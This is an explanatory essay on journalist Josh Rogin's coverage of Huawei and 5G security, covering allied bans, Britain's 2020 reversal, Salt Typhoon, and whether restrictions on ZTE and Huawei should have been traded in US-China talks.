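# Josh Rogin on Huawei, 5G and allied network security

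## Who Josh Rogin is and what the Huawei dispute was about

Josh Rogin is an American journalist who has written about foreign policy and national security for The Washington Post since 2016. His main subject is China, and his coverage came to include Huawei, a Chinese company and the world's largest seller of telecommunications equipment, when the first Trump administration set out to keep its equipment out of allied countries' new mobile networks. Rogin reported on the resulting dispute and also took a side in it. The administration argued that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on those networks or disrupt them. Huawei denied this, and some allies thought they could manage the risk. Officials in Washington disagreed among themselves about how far to go and what they might accept in return for stopping.

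### Rogin's career and how he works

Rogin studied international affairs at George Washington University and spent time at Sophia University in Tokyo. His first newspaper job was covering the Pentagon for the Asahi Shimbun, a Japanese daily. He then worked for Federal Computer Week, a trade magazine about government technology, and later for Congressional Quarterly, Foreign Policy, The Daily Beast, Newsweek and Bloomberg View.

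By his own account, Rogin became interested in China before his career began. In 2003, while working as a paralegal, he came across State Department documents on Chinese support for the Sudanese government during the genocide in Darfur. He calls this discovery his "awakening" in *Chaos Under Heaven*, his 2021 book on American policy towards China under Trump, and says he wants to produce the same effect in his readers. According to a short review in Publishers Weekly, Rogin argues that the administration was right to confront China over trade and national security, but that infighting led it to do so badly.

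Rogin is the lead global security analyst at Washington Post Intelligence, according to biographical notes from the McCain Institute and the Global Taiwan Institute, both titled *Josh Rogin*. Many profiles still describe him only as a columnist, which is out of date. Washington Post Intelligence is the part of the paper that produces analysis for professional readers on global security, technology and AI, energy and climate, and health care, according to *Yun-Hee Kim*, the Milken Institute's profile of its deputy editor. Rogin also seems to still write for a general audience. His author page on InoSMI, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, is titled *Джош Рогин* and lists a Washington Post article about the president of Finland under the date 6 October 2026.

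His columns appeared in the Post's opinion pages, but much of their content is news. He talks to officials, some named and some not, obtains documents, and builds an argument from this material, often within a single column. The best-known example, which does not concern Huawei, is an April 2020 column about diplomatic cables in which American embassy staff had reported on a coronavirus laboratory in Wuhan two years earlier. CJR, the Columbia Journalism Review, remarked that the piece contained "bombshell new reporting" even though it ran in the opinion section. The cables were real, and Rogin had obtained the first of them, but his interpretation was disputed. The Post published the text of that cable in July 2020. It does mention a shortage of the trained staff such a laboratory needs to operate safely, but the virologist Angela Rasmussen objected that it raised no concern about the research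 itself. Pekingnology's *Josh Rogin's WashPo column & book misrepresents a U.S. diplomatic cable*, a newsletter essay of some 3,900 words, tried to refute the column.

The book shows the same habits at greater length. In his review, *China's aggression and the Trump administration's shortsightedness*, Jude Blanchette, then a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, writes that Rogin had "exceptional access" to the administration's main figures. He cites a December 2016 scene in which the Chinese official Yang Jiechi lectures Trump's incoming team for at least two hours. Persuasion's review, *Seeing China Clearly*, retells the book's account of how American officials delayed telling Trump that Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive and the founder's daughter, because he was at dinner with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and they worried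 about what he might do.

No outsider can check a scene like that against a transcript. It depends on what the people in the room chose to tell a columnist, and people in a divided White House had reasons to talk to one. A document that Rogin quotes therefore deserves more weight than an unnamed official's account of a meeting, and both deserve more weight than the inferences he draws from them. He is also stronger on recent events inside the government than on earlier history. Blanchette finds the book "rather ahistoric" about relations with China before Trump. A largely admiring review of *Chaos Under Heaven* in the New York Journal of Books points out small errors, including the claim that the diplomat George Kennan had a Harvard doctorate. These weaknesses don't discredit Rogin's reporting on who wanted what in Washington, but good sources in the White House cannot settle an engineering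 question, such as whether an operator can safely use a Huawei antenna.

Rogin is openly critical of Huawei. When the company offered him a trip to its headquarters, he refused on Twitter, saying that Huawei "acts as an arm of a foreign government intelligence agency". The South China Morning Post reprinted the message.

### Huawei and the parts of a 5G network

Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded Huawei in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen in 1987 as a small supplier of telephone switches. Phenomenal World (2025) puts its sales at more than $100 billion a year and lists products from 5G infrastructure and video-conferencing equipment to smartphones and watches. Huawei also supplies chips and digital systems to China's AI and electric-car industries, and it is a key company in the Digital Silk Road, Beijing's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad. Its main competitors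 in mobile networks are Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland, Samsung of South Korea and ZTE, a smaller Chinese company. No large American company makes a full range of the same equipment, so Washington had no American alternative to offer the allies it was asking to give up Huawei.

5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks. Operators began opening 5G networks to the public in 2019. They are faster than 4G networks, have less delay and can serve many more devices in one place. Their designers meant them to connect factories, vehicles and power grids as well as phones. Governments took an interest in the suppliers because, if a country runs its machines over the network, a failure or an act of sabotage does damage well beyond the telephone system.

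Every mobile network has two main parts, and a good deal of the Huawei dispute turns on the difference between them.

The radio access network consists of the antennas and base stations that link devices to the rest of the system. When somebody opens a web page on a phone, the phone sends a radio signal to a nearby antenna. The base station turns the signal into data and divides the airwaves among the devices within range. A national operator needs thousands of these sites, often tens of thousands, and they account for most of its equipment spending.

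The data travel from the base station to the core network, usually by fibre-optic cable. The core runs in a small number of data centres, where the operator's computers check that the SIM card belongs to a paying customer, keep track of which base station the phone is near, and pass the data on to the internet or to another phone. An intruder who controlled the core could learn who was calling whom across the whole country, or divert the traffic. An intruder in one base station could reach only the devices around it, but a supplier with equipment in thousands of base stations could reach many more.

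Governments that wanted a compromise tried to keep Huawei out of the core while letting it sell antennas, as Britain did in January 2020. The division between the core and the antennas is less clear in 5G than it was in 4G, because operators can move some of the core's work nearer to the antennas to cut delay.

### Two American policies

People have used "the Huawei ban" to refer to two different policies, one on what allies bought from Huawei and the other on what American companies sold to it.

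The administration's first policy was persuasion, because the United States cannot forbid a British or German operator to buy Swedish, Korean or Chinese equipment. It used visits, warnings and the threat to share less intelligence. That threat mattered most within the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The American effort to keep allies from using Huawei equipment had poor results at first. In February 2019, Fortune (2019) wrote that Australia had shunned Huawei but that Germany and Britain were reportedly leaning towards letting their operators buy from it. At the mobile industry's annual fair in Barcelona that month, Guo Ping, then one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, denied on stage that the company had given Beijing secret access to its equipment, and drew laughter with a joke about Prism, the American surveillance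 programme that Edward Snowden had exposed. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo both urged allies to stay away from Huawei. When reports emerged that Britain had decided to use its equipment in parts of the 5G network anyway, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations observed that Europe and the United States agreed about Russia but not about China. After Britain's prime minister formally announced the decision, The Wilson Quarterly (2020) went further and judged that global consensus had "turned decisively against" the American effort. That was a fair picture of how things looked in the spring, but Britain reversed its decision that July.

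The second policy relied on American law and needed no ally's consent. Its main instrument is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which companies may export controlled American goods and technology, such as chips and software, only with a licence, which the government may refuse. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts, that the organisation is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to. Removing an organisation requires a unanimous vote. When the department listed Huawei in May 2019, it announced that it would presume against granting licences. The most visible effect for consumers was that new Huawei phones lost Google's apps.

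A listing does not stop anyone from buying the organisation's products. It is understandable that people think it does, because on the day the department announced Huawei's listing, Trump also signed an order that allowed the government to block American purchases of foreign telecommunications equipment.

The listing also did not cover most chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, even when the factories used American machines. A year later, the Commerce Department moved to restrict those chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

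The two policies are independent, so an ally can ban Huawei while American chipmakers still supply it, or keep buying Huawei's antennas while the United States cuts off its chips. An American president can ease an export restriction during trade negotiations, but he cannot lift a ban that the Australian government has imposed. It was never quite clear what the two policies together were supposed to achieve. In *Trump’s Huawei plan might work, but he needs allies*, David Ignatius, another Washington Post columnist, asked whether Trump wanted to destroy Huawei as a 5G competitor or only to shrink its market. The answer matters for any bargain, because a government that wants to destroy a company has little reason to negotiate over it.

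### Chronology

- **October 2012:** The House Intelligence Committee urges American network operators to avoid equipment from Huawei and ZTE.
- **June 2018:** The Trump administration agrees to lift an export ban on ZTE in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.
- **August 2018:** Australia shuts Huawei out of its 5G networks.
- **December 2018:** Canadian police arrest Meng Wanzhou in Vancouver at the request of the United States.
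- **May 2019:** The US Commerce Department puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- **January 2020:** Britain admits Huawei to the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, with a cap on its share.
- **May 2020:** The Commerce Department applies the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei.
- **July 2020:** Britain reverses course and orders operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.
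- **July 2024:** Germany and its mobile operators agree to take Huawei and ZTE components out of 5G core networks by the end of 2026.
- **January 2026:** The European Commission proposes a law that would oblige mobile operators to remove high-risk suppliers.

### The points in dispute

The first dispute is whether allies should ban Huawei from their 5G networks entirely, or can keep it out of the most sensitive parts and manage the risk in the rest. The second is whether a president may trade restrictions on Huawei for concessions on other issues. Trump's 2018 reprieve for ZTE made many in Washington fear that he would. The third is whether the United States was building a competitive 5G system while it told its allies not to use Huawei's. Rogin took up this question in a 2019 column on radio spectrum.

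## Should allies ban Huawei from their 5G networks?

Rogin's premise is that Huawei works for Chinese intelligence, as he said when he refused the company's press trip in 2019. He added that Washington Post rules and his own ethics forbade him to take thousands of dollars in gifts from it. In his South China Morning Post column *US hack feigns outrage at Huawei’s ‘bribe’*, Alex Lo called Rogin a virtue-signalling hack. Lo wrote that many multinationals and government agencies, including American ones, pay for such trips and generally do not restrict what their guests publish. He saw the offer as public relations with plenty of spin, not bribery.

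Lo is right about the custom, but he seems to have read "thousands of dollars" as cash. Rogin was probably counting flights and hotels. The dispute over press trips has little bearing on the accusation about intelligence, which is what matters to a government choosing a supplier.

Rogin stated as fact that Huawei acts for Chinese intelligence. An American official was more careful in a speech published by the USC US-China Institute, where he argued that firms like Huawei are not genuinely private and can "for some purposes act as arms of the state". Eva Dou, who wrote a history of the company, describes a more awkward relationship with the state. ChinaTalk's *The House of Huawei*, an interview about her book, covers how Huawei outcompeted China's state-owned telecommunications companies before it became a national champion. She told The Diplomat, in an exchange quoted on Schneier on Security's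 *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance*, that Huawei had resisted becoming too entangled with Beijing because its founder feared losing his competitive edge. But she added that technology companies in both China and the United States must meet their governments' national security demands.

An ally could accept Dou's account, reject Rogin's, and still have a reason to ban Huawei. Operators keep network equipment for many years, so they have to consider both what Huawei does now and what Beijing might order it to do in a future crisis.

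### The argument for a ban

The practical case for a ban begins with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Huawei maintains that the law does not require it to plant back doors (hidden ways into its equipment), and Ren Zhengfei has said he would refuse such an order. But even if he is sincere, a Chinese company has no independent court in which to resist its security services, as Apple did when it fought the FBI in 2016 over an order to help unlock an iPhone. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 19*, even the British officials who wanted to keep using Huawei accepted that Beijing could order it to spy.

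A base station's manufacturer regularly updates its software to fix faults and add functions, and the manufacturer's engineers often log in remotely to maintain it. Inspecting one version therefore reveals little about the next. Even if Huawei's record were spotless, it could still send a harmful update if Beijing asked for one. Operators can reduce the danger by testing updates before installing them and by controlling remote access. Encryption also protects the content of many messages from whoever runs the equipment, but it doesn't stop a hostile supplier from recording who contacts whom or shutting base stations down.

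The last step is meant to rule out a compromise in which allies buy Huawei's antennas but keep the company out of the core network. Mike Burgess, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, said in October 2018 that the distinction between core and edge "collapses" in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it. His agency had advised on Australia's ban two months earlier. A White House official told Politico in January 2020 that a government could not safely leave even one section of the network to a supplier it did not trust, a remark that The Washington Times (2020) repeated.

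American politicians added an argument about values, on which the two parties agreed. Pelosi (2020), in *Speaker Pelosi Remarks at Munich Security Conference*, accused China of trying to "export its digital autocracy" through Huawei and of threatening economic retaliation against countries that refused its technology. Asked whether she agreed with Trump's China policy, she said they agreed on this. She wanted an international alternative to Huawei, and when the moderator asked whether "democratic companies" meant only American ones, she said no. She also said that the People's Liberation Army had created Huawei, which goes beyond the public evidence. Ren founded the company after leaving the army.

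The administration backed its case with threats. In February 2019, Pompeo warned that the United States might stop sharing information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems, and might be unable to keep an embassy or military outpost there, according to Axios' *Allies question U.S. hardline on Huawei* (2019). According to The Wilson Quarterly, he backtracked when he returned to Europe about a year later. He and his colleagues still warned of the danger but insisted that the important intelligence relationships would remain as strong as ever. European governments must have concluded that they could buy from Huawei without losing American intelligence.

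### Britain's attempt to manage the risk

Britain was the hardest case for Washington because British experts knew Huawei's equipment well and also distrusted the company. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had always classed Huawei as a higher risk. It assumed that any supplier's equipment might fail or be used maliciously, and it advised operators to build networks that could withstand either.

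The government announced its compromise on 28 January 2020. Julie Smith explained that day in *What to Watch*, a set of comments from the German Marshall Fund, that Huawei, as a high-risk vendor, could supply nothing for the core or near sensitive places such as military bases and nuclear sites. Elsewhere it could provide up to 35 percent of the network. The cap ensured that operators would always have a second supplier, so no order from Beijing could shut down the whole country's network. WEXT (2020) reported that Peter Singer of the New America think tank called the outcome "a major loss for American national security, foreign policy and technology policy".

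British officials agreed with Burgess that some core functions would move out towards the antennas, but replied that these functions would remain identifiable and that the state could bar Huawei from performing them wherever the computers stood. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee likewise found no technical grounds for excluding the company completely. So the two governments agreed about how 5G works but disagreed about whether regulators could keep Huawei out of the core functions over many years of upgrades. Britain's approach is technically sound, but it requires constant supervision of operators who want to save money.

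GPPi's *Britain Knows It's Selling Out Its National Security to Huawei* (2020), a commentary from a Berlin think tank, argued that Britain's logic for excluding ZTE also applied to Huawei. Two years earlier, Britain had excluded ZTE from its telecommunications infrastructure over national security risks that it said nobody could mitigate. The commentary attributed the inconsistency to business interests and anxiety about Brexit. Another, more defensible reason was that operators had already installed a great deal of Huawei equipment, which Britain had spent years examining.

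### What the inspectors found

The examination took place in Banbury, Oxfordshire, at a centre that Huawei opened in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and read the company's source code. From 2014, an oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre supervised the work and published a report each year.

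In 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in how Huawei wrote software. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the code they read in Banbury was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building software from source code did not reliably produce the same result twice. The board concluded that it could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks over the long term.

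They did not find a back door. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Its head, Ciaran Martin, told reporters in Brussels in February 2019 that he would have to report any evidence of "malevolence" by Huawei and had not yet had to do so. The blog Moon of Alabama (2019), which is hostile to American policy, reprinted the remark and concluded that Britain saw no danger in using Huawei. This misreads Martin, because he had just described Britain's oversight of the company as perhaps the toughest in the world, and Britain would not have set up such strict oversight if it thought Huawei was harmless.

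These findings only partly support either side. Inspectors had access to the source code for years and found no planted back door, which is real evidence against Rogin's claim that Huawei acts as an intelligence service. But the sloppy code contains many accidental flaws that hackers from China or elsewhere could use instead of a back door. A clean inspection is also less reassuring because it is hard to match the inspected source code to the installed software.

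### The missing evidence and the missing alternative

Other European governments had no centre like the one in Banbury, and many asked Washington for proof. Fortune (2019) reported in April that Nick Read, the chief executive of Vodafone, had complained that the Americans had shown European authorities no evidence. German security officials said they had "not received any concrete indications against Huawei". Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said in Washington that he supervised intelligence himself and had received no report that Huawei threatened his country, according to the Washington Examiner's *European diplomat dismisses Pompeo’s warnings that Huawei partnerships risk NATO’s security*. He also had reasons not to look for a threat, because Hungary was Huawei's hub in Central Europe and about 70 percent of Hungarians depended on the company.

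Washington eventually showed its allies some evidence. GPPi cites a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt about a confidential Foreign Office memo, which said the United States had presented clear intelligence at the end of 2019 that Huawei cooperated with China's security authorities. In February 2020, American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly use the access points that carriers build into networks for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it. If the officials were right, this is the best support for Rogin's premise. But the underlying intelligence remains secret, and the British, who routinely saw American intelligence, still chose to admit Huawei in January 2020.

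The South China Morning Post's *Behind-the-scenes book reveals US-Britain battle over Huawei 5G* recounts a scene from Richard Kerbaj's history of the Five Eyes, in which Matthew Pottinger, then the White House's senior Asia official, argued about Huawei with GCHQ officials in London in 2019. One of the British participants remembered "five hours of shouting" and a message that amounted to "you have no idea how evil China is". He is unnamed and was on the other side of the argument, so his description of Pottinger's manner should be treated with caution. But the message he recalls fits the administration's public case, which relied more on the nature of the Chinese state than on technical findings about Huawei's products.

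Europeans also objected to the cost of a ban. Operators told their governments that 5G would arrive later and cost more without Huawei, whose equipment was relatively cheap. At the Munich conference where Pelosi spoke, Europeans responded to the American warnings by asking what the alternative was. According to War on the Rocks, they complained that the United States had none to offer at a comparable cost. They could have bought from Ericsson or Nokia, so their objection was to the price and the loss of a competitor. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated in 2019 that a ban on Chinese suppliers would cost Europe 55 billion euros and delay 5G by 18 months. Its members were Huawei's customers, so the figure is best treated as the top of the range.

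A government could reasonably pay that price to remove a serious danger, but voters and operators are much harder to persuade if the ally warning of the danger won't publish evidence of it.

### Why Britain changed its mind

On 14 July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, welcomed the decision in Fox News Radio's *United States, Welcomes The Decision” National Security Advisor Robert O’Brien* and spoke of an untrusted supplier with "back doors for the Chinese Communist Party".

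The British government gave a different reason. In May the Commerce Department had restricted the chips that foreign factories could make for Huawei. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, said this would force the company to use Chinese components and so create new security risks. His reasoning is coherent, because Britain's system depended on its inspectors knowing the products, and they would now face redesigned equipment with unfamiliar chips from a supplier that might struggle to deliver at all. But the American government had created this risk itself with its export controls, which led Britain to ban Huawei within two months, after two years of American warnings had failed to do so.

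Several writers doubted that chips were the real reason for Britain's U-turn. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Boris Johnson’s Remarkable U-Turn From Sinophile to China Hawk* argues that Trump's furious reaction in January had shaken Johnson, who saw little sign that Biden would be softer as president. CSIS's *The United Kingdom’s Policy U-Turn on Huawei* also cites Britain's hope for an American trade deal, which had great symbolic value after Brexit even though forecasts put its benefit at only 0.16 percent of British GDP. Some in London had also long worried about defence cooperation with the United States. Gavin Williamson lost his job as defence secretary in 2019 over an alleged leak about Huawei, and CSIS links the leak to his fear that the Americans would reduce that cooperation.

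The British government also faced pressure at home, where 38 Conservative members of Parliament voted against it in March 2020 to demand a deadline for Huawei's removal. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, then testified to a UK parliamentary committee that Huawei threatened the "special relationship and the civilised world".

None of these explanations requires anyone to have caught Huawei spying, and the British government did not say that it had. If it had discovered active espionage in its phone network, it would probably not have given operators seven years to remove the equipment. The reversal therefore lends little support to Rogin's premise, but it does show that a middle-sized ally could not maintain its own Huawei policy for long once Washington had decided to break the company's supply chain. Malcolm Chalmers of the defence institute RUSI concluded that Britain depended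 on American decisions at least as much as on Chinese ones (quoted in RUSI's *Boris Johnson Follows Washington’s Lead on Huawei*).

In Britain, spiked's *What's really behind the Huawei ban?* (2020) said the ban would add £2 billion in costs and cause a two-year delay, and called the security case for it weak. Constanze Stelzenmüller wrote in *Europe faces a fateful choice on Huawei* that most EU countries had hidden behind Britain's assurance that it could manage the risk. Britain's decision removed that excuse, so they now had to make the argument themselves or drop it.

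### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024, Americans learned that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into US telephone companies. The White House counted at least nine victims, and press reports named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen among them. The intruders collected records of who had called whom, particularly around Washington, and listened to some calls by people in politics. They reportedly also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, the same systems through which American officials had said Huawei could spy on its customers.

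The big American carriers did not run their networks on Huawei equipment, yet China still obtained much of what a ban is supposed to deny it. According to an advisory that the United States and a dozen allies issued in August 2025, the hackers mostly got in through known flaws that operators had not patched in routers and other devices, including products of the American company Cisco.

This weakens the argument that a ban is sufficient protection. Excluding Huawei closes one way into a network, perhaps an important one, because a supplier has legitimate access that a hacker must steal, but it doesn't fix unpatched routers. A country that spends billions replacing antennas and neglects ordinary maintenance may end up no safer.

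The case also strengthens part of the argument for a ban. After Salt Typhoon, it is no longer reasonable to doubt that Beijing would risk penetrating a Western phone network on a large scale. The same advisory linked the campaign to three Chinese technology companies, none of them Huawei, that supplied the country's intelligence services, so private firms had done roughly what Rogin accused Huawei of doing.

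Washington has concluded that it should remove more Chinese equipment. Congress has paid to replace the Huawei equipment that some small rural carriers had installed. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission was still acting to remove older Chinese technology from American core networks, according to FDD's *Huawei*, a page of work by a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China.

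### The rules in late 2026

Britain's deadline of December 2027 stands. In October 2022 the government turned its instructions into legal orders to 35 companies and gave them until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks. BT missed that date for some of its 2G and 3G services.

Germany has moved more slowly because it has more to replace. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei supplied 59 percent of the country's 5G radio access network. Under the agreement of July 2024, operators must remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the Chinese software that manages the antennas and the links behind them, but they can keep the antennas themselves. Britain adopted a similar compromise in January 2020, without a rule about who controls the software, and abandoned it six months later.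 Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since promised to allow no Chinese components in 6G, the next generation of networks. *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe Revisited* (Rühlig 2025), a study for the French institute Ifri, draws lessons for that rollout from Germany's experience.

The European Union has so far left the choice to its members. Its 5G "toolbox" of January 2020 recommends that governments restrict high-risk suppliers in the most sensitive parts of their networks, but it is not law, and members have applied it very unevenly. The Commission's proposal of January 2026 would give operators 36 months to remove a supplier's key components after the EU put that supplier on a list. The European Parliament and the member governments must both approve the proposal before it becomes law. If they do, Germany may have to reconsider its decision to leave the antennas in place.

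## Should restrictions on Huawei be traded for other concessions?

Rogin addressed this question in May 2018, in a Washington Post column about ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese competitor. He had obtained an English copy of the "Framework Arrangement on Promoting Balanced Development on Bilateral Trade", which set out Beijing's position for the next round of trade talks. The paper's fifth point concerned ZTE.

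A month earlier, the Commerce Department had banned American firms from selling components to ZTE for seven years. Adam Taylor's *How Trump's ZTE deal could undercut his foreign policy* explained that the department believed ZTE had broken a 2017 settlement, in which it accepted a $1.19 billion fine for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea. Without American parts, ZTE was close to collapse. Beijing wanted Washington to "listen attentively to ZTE's plea", give the company credit for better compliance and adjust the ban. On 13 May, two days before the Chinese envoy Liu He was due in Washington, Trump tweeted that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business.

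Rogin thought this was bad negotiating. Trump was giving up "the one piece of leverage" that had Beijing's attention, and had received nothing concrete for it. Rogin thought China would conclude that the United States was unwilling to take on larger economic fights. Beijing also wanted other concessions, he wrote, including an end to the sanctions that followed the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, looser export restrictions on integrated circuits, and permission for American government agencies to buy Chinese information technology. If Trump conceded all that, Rogin wrote, he would be surrendering before the fight had really begun.

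The column also mentions that American intelligence agencies regarded ZTE's technology as a security risk. This fits awkwardly with the argument about leverage, which implies that Trump was entitled to trade the ban away and merely asked for too little. Soybean purchases would not reduce any danger ZTE posed. Rogin relied mostly on the argument that Trump asked for too little.

### What ZTE paid

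The reprieve came with conditions, which Brookings describes as the press first reported them: a further $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow against future offences, a new board and executive team within 30 days, and unrestricted site visits to check how ZTE used American parts. The company also had to accept a compliance team that the Americans chose and ZTE paid for. A year later, Wang wrote in *Xi Jinping’s ZTE concession to Donald Trump still haunts Chinese negotiators* that this arrangement reminded Beijing of past humiliations by Western powers and made it warier of American demands for enforcement in the trade talks.

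So Rogin's word for what Trump did, "caved", describes the tweet better than the settlement, which came a few weeks after the column. Zhao and Stanton (2018), in *SinoTech*, also describe the rescue as an exchange for a package of Chinese concessions. But it did not settle the trade dispute, and the first large American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect that July.

The more lasting objection was that ZTE's ban was a legal punishment for breaking sanctions, and the United States does not usually bargain over punishments. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Post he was "flabbergasted", a remark quoted by Good Authority, a political science site. Taylor pointed out that Washington was then pressing European companies to stop trading with Iran. Those companies could now reasonably hope to settle any trouble by appealing to the president.

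Some observers immediately thought of Huawei, which American prosecutors were also investigating over sanctions. Axios' *Trump's trade war* (2018) suggested that China could build on the ZTE decision to free Huawei, the bigger company. But it also suggested that the harshest available penalty may be unwise against a country strong enough to fight back.

### Huawei enters the trade talks

Trump said in December 2018 that he would "certainly intervene" in Meng Wanzhou's case if it served national security and what he called the largest trade deal ever made. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Huawei, the U.S., and Its Anxious Allies* argued that such hints made an already difficult decision harder for allies. Two Canadian operators, for example, faced a bill of more than $1 billion to remove Huawei equipment. In February 2019, Trump told reporters that he would discuss the American indictments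 of Huawei with prosecutors as the trade deal neared completion, according to Fortune (2019).

In *Chaos Under Heaven*, Rogin writes that whenever the United States took a law enforcement or national security action against China, "Xi would try to throw it into the trade negotiations. It often worked." In the book's account of Huawei, as summarised in Axios' *The inside story on Trump's confrontation with Beijing* (2021), the security agencies warned that the company was a threat, and Trump repeatedly offered to include it in the talks.

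The book attributes the inconsistency partly to Trump and partly to the people competing for his attention. According to Persuasion's review, Steve Bannon led the "superhawks", while John Bolton, Matthew Pottinger and Matt Turpin were among the hardliners on the National Security Council, who had allies around Pompeo at the State Department. What Rogin calls the Wall Street clique opposed them. It included the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, the economic adviser Gary Cohn, and billionaire friends of the president such as Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone. Rogin had already described part of this contest in the ZTE column, where officials told him that Mnuchin and Cohn's successor, Larry Kudlow, were winning and that Mnuchin was trying to sideline the trade hawks Robert Lighthizer and Peter Navarro.

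According to Axios, the book draws especially on interviews with Bannon, Pottinger and Turpin. All three belonged to the camps that wanted to confront China, so the book probably presents the Treasury's reasons less favorably than Mnuchin would. The main claim doesn't depend on their accounts, though, because Trump made his offers in public.

### The listing and the temporary licences

The administration held off on listing Huawei while the trade talks were going well. It acted in May 2019, the month the talks stalled and Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods, which made the listing look like a trade measure. James Lewis of CSIS told TechCentral that he could not see how officials could "cut much slack for Huawei, without actually endangering national security".

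The Commerce Department listed Huawei together with 68 foreign affiliates so that the company could not order its chips through a subsidiary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019). Within days the department also issued a 90-day temporary general licence for business such as maintaining existing networks and updating phones already in use. It kept renewing the licence until August 2020. The official reason was to give American carriers, many of them small and rural, time to find other suppliers. RANE (2019), a risk consultancy, found these licences too narrow to relieve American technology suppliers of much uncertainty. It also concluded that the White House regarded Huawei as both a bargaining chip and a strategic target.

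Trump encouraged that view. Days after the listing, he said he could imagine Huawei "being possibly included" in a trade deal. *Huawei is national security issue, not trade football for our leaders*, an opinion piece in The Hill, called this exactly the wrong message because it would undo the progress American officials had made in persuading Europeans.

### The offer at Osaka

Trump met Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka on 29 June 2019 and agreed to let American companies resume some sales to Huawei, excluding anything that affected national security. He tweeted that he had done so "[a]t the request of our High Tech companies, and President Xi", a statement the Alliance for American Manufacturing quoted with dismay. In return, China resumed negotiations and, by Trump's account, would buy large amounts of American farm produce. The NZ Herald reported that Beijing had not expected to win so much.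 *Huawei Lifeline Shows Trump Prefers Business Deals Over Cold War* (Donnan, 2019) quotes Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, who called it "a big concession" and said it was unclear what the United States had received.

There were serious arguments for Trump's offer. CSIS's *Not Much of a Concession on Huawei* estimated that Huawei would have had to stop production within 12 months without American parts it could not replace. That threat gave Washington leverage in negotiations, and it could withdraw the reprieve at any time. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic minority leader in the Senate, also called Huawei "one of few potent levers" for making China trade fairly. Culpan (2019) cited his remark as evidence that Trump was not alone in mixing trade and technology.

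The restrictions also cost American companies sales. Huawei had spent about $11 billion with American suppliers in 2018, and The Strategist, published by an Australian defence institute, named Qualcomm, Intel and Broadcom among the companies that did not want to lose this revenue. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so a ban on ordinary components can weaken the American lead it is meant to protect. If Huawei can buy an equivalent part in Japan or Korea, the ban costs the American supplier an order without hurting Huawei.

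Kevin Allison of GZERO Media criticised Trump's position, writing that Huawei could be a bargaining chip or a truly existential threat to national security, but not both. The Diplomat (2019) reported that other Asian governments had taken the sanctions as a sign of how seriously Washington viewed the danger. If the Americans now backed off, sceptics would conclude that they had exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

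The president's offer to relax pressure on Huawei in return for farm purchases made his own officials' warnings about the company harder to believe. The public evidence of Huawei's wrongdoing was thin, as European governments kept saying, so they had to judge the danger partly by American behaviour. An administration could still sensibly let Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei while warning Germany against Huawei antennas, since the sales did not affect the antennas' safety. It is difficult to establish how far the president's offer influenced any one ally.

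The Osaka offer changed less than either side expected. Huawei stayed on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department did not start granting licences under the new policy until November. Senator Marco Rubio had threatened to pass a bill with a veto-proof majority to make the ban permanent, so Trump had less freedom to bargain than he implied.

### Raimondo's confirmation

Congress tried to remove that freedom when the presidency changed hands. At her confirmation hearing on 26 January 2021, Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's nominee for commerce secretary, declined to promise that Huawei would stay on the list, as the Washington Examiner's *Biden commerce secretary nominee won’t commit to keeping Huawei on US blacklist* (2021) reported. She said she would review the policy. The White House was already reviewing all the security measures it had inherited, but its press secretary had also called Huawei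 an "untrusted vendor", according to the law firm Barnes Richardson.

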